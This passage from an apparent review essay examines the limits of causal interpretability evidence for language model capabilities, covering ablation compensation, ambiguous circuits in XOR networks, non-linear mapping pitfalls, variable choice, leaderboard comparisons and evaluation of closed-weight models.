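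Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses left out of the fit. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies used different tasks and components.

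If a benchmark score stays the same after researchers damage a component, the model can do without that component, but it may still have helped to produce the original answers. To find out, researchers can disable the component while holding later components at their normal activity, or also disable the components they suspect of taking over its role.

Compensation can also take time. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depended on input from the silenced one. A comparable check would be to train the damaged language model briefly on text without mathematics. If its GSM8K score quickly returned, the damage had probably disrupted the mathematical skill without removing it.

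### Several explanations can pass the same test

XOR is a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. We can compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. We can also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activity had the predicted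 results. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches.

In other experiments with simple logical functions, Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so their circuits may be less ambiguous than those of a network that only computes XOR, but no one can enumerate a language model's circuits to check. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

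Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the swap test can become meaningless. The test requires a map from parts of the network's activity to variables in the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, such as a direction across many neurons. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

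This is possible because the network's activity usually differs from one input to the next, so it still contains all the information in the prompt. A flexible enough map can compute the variable from that information, change it, and convert the result into activity that leads to the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. In the task about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues got the predicted answer in 100% of swaps in untrained language models with random parameters.

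A simple control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is not evidence of anything the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps could be simpler in models with more training, so researchers could report how complicated a map each network requires.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained language model that carries a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

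The existence of several valid explanations matters more for some claims than for others. The finding that damaging one circuit lowers the GSM8K score remains true even if damaging another circuit would also lower it. But if a calculation algorithm and a lookup algorithm both pass the test, it is much harder to defend the claim that the model calculates its sums rather than looking them up. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept several explanations. To claim that a particular capability produced a score, a researcher has to find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, or claim only what the explanations have in common.

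### Who chooses the variables?

Each of these experiments starts from a list of variables, such as Kim and colleagues' ten abilities or the steps of an algorithm. Causal analysis can show whether changing a listed variable changes the score, but not which variables belong on the list.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether obesity causes early death. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which affect lifespan very differently, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the weight changes. The question "Would this model score lower if its mathematical reasoning were weaker?" is at least as vague. According to this argument, researchers must use judgement to choose the variables before any causal analysis, and no formula can validate their choice.

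Joshi and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct list of variables, but argue that the choice is not arbitrary, because the available interventions limit which variables researchers can tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, if the topic and sentiment of a set of texts always change together, no method can separate them using those texts. GSM8K problems test reading and arithmetic together, so separating the two skills requires problems that vary the demands on one and hold the demands on the other fixed.

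Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists could still find information about a task in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to that information. Someone who had assumed that single neurons were the right unit would have missed this.

These replies still require judgement, but they allow evidence to count against a bad choice. Suppose one team weakens "mathematical reasoning" by leaving worked arithmetic out of the training data, and another by disabling neurons. If both interventions lower the same benchmarks in the same proportions, the variable is probably defined well enough. If the first mostly causes wrong sums and the second misread questions, the teams have changed two different things and given them the same name.

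### Is reasoning too broad to find?

Freiesleben doubts that interpretability research can support causal claims about broad capabilities. He argues that its successes concern narrow things like facts about places (Paris), objects (the Golden Gate Bridge), and operations (addition). To show that reasoning is a real attribute of a model, researchers would need a robust link between the model's internal structure and the whole range of behaviour we call reasoning.

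Han and colleagues' results are the best available test of this objection. Their formal reasoning domain includes nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven that involve code or simple algorithms. Neurons that mattered for one task often mattered for others that looked different. The overlap extends well beyond addition, so the objection no longer holds in its original form.

But the results don't show a single reasoning mechanism either. For two tasks in the same domain, the neurons important to both made up an average of 12.9% of those important to either, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 1,500 important neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 340, so more than three-quarters of the neurons important to one task are not important to the other. The study's "formal reasoning" might therefore be several partly overlapping processes,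 like Thomson's dice.

The method also leaves out much of what GSM8K requires. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's importance only at the last token before the answer, so they would miss neurons that matter only earlier, while the model is reading the problem. Their tasks also require an immediate answer, whereas a model solving a GSM8K problem usually plans several steps, writes them down and uses its earlier results. Freiesleben's objection still applies to that kind of reasoning.

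### From one network to a leaderboard

A circuit could be essential to every model's GSM8K score and explain none of the differences between models, because it works equally well in all of them. Damaging it would lower every model's score, but the factors that analysts fit to leaderboard data describe only the differences between models.

Repeating a damage experiment in more models does not by itself explain why some models score higher than others. Han and colleagues found that the pattern of damage was similar across their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. But for each model, they kept only the problems it answered correctly and only the tasks on which it did reasonably well. That is a sensible way to study how models solve problems, but it excludes the failures that separate strong models from weak ones on a leaderboard.

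To explain those differences, researchers would have to do four things:

1. Find the corresponding component in each model without using the benchmark.
2. Measure how well it works in each model.
3. Check that it works better in the models with higher scores, including among models of similar scale.
4. Change it in some of the models and see whether the gap in scores narrows as predicted.

The first step is difficult because networks have no standard numbering, so neuron 500 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing simplified descriptions of the circuits, though a circuit can have more than one such description. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size even when different components carry it out. Researchers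 may therefore have more success matching algorithms than neurons.

The number of models is less of an obstacle than it seems. Han and colleagues cite research showing that further training largely preserves a base model's circuits. Models with the same base are therefore not independent replications, but researchers may not need to study every one. Kim and colleagues report that profiling a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes a few hours of processor time. At that rate, researchers could profile dozens of models.

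The fourth step is also easier with models that share a base, because their parameters correspond one to one. Suppose two descendants of one base model score 80% and 60% on GSM8K. A researcher could copy the parameters of the formal reasoning neurons from the stronger model into the weaker one. If the weaker model's score rose to 75%, and copying the same number of other parameters had little effect, those neurons would account for much of the difference. This would test the causal claim about leaderboards more directly than any damage experiment, though the result would apply only to that pair of models.

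### What outsiders can do when the weights are closed

Outsiders cannot perform any of these interventions when a company keeps a model's parameters (its weights) secret, as the developers of the leading models do. Outsiders can still change the test and, if the company sells a fine-tuning service, train versions of the model on material they choose. But these experiments do not show what happens inside the model.

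Outsiders can also use open models to form predictions about closed ones. If damaging a component makes an open model fail to carry digits, they can check whether a closed model makes more mistakes on sums that require carrying. A match would be weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes.

Stronger evidence requires the company's cooperation. An outside evaluator could write down in advance how to select the components, how much general harm the control should do and which benchmarks to use. The company could then run the experiment without releasing the weights. The evaluator would need to see every result, including the failed controls. If the company could choose among many interventions after seeing the scores, it would probably find one that appeared to support the capability it advertises.
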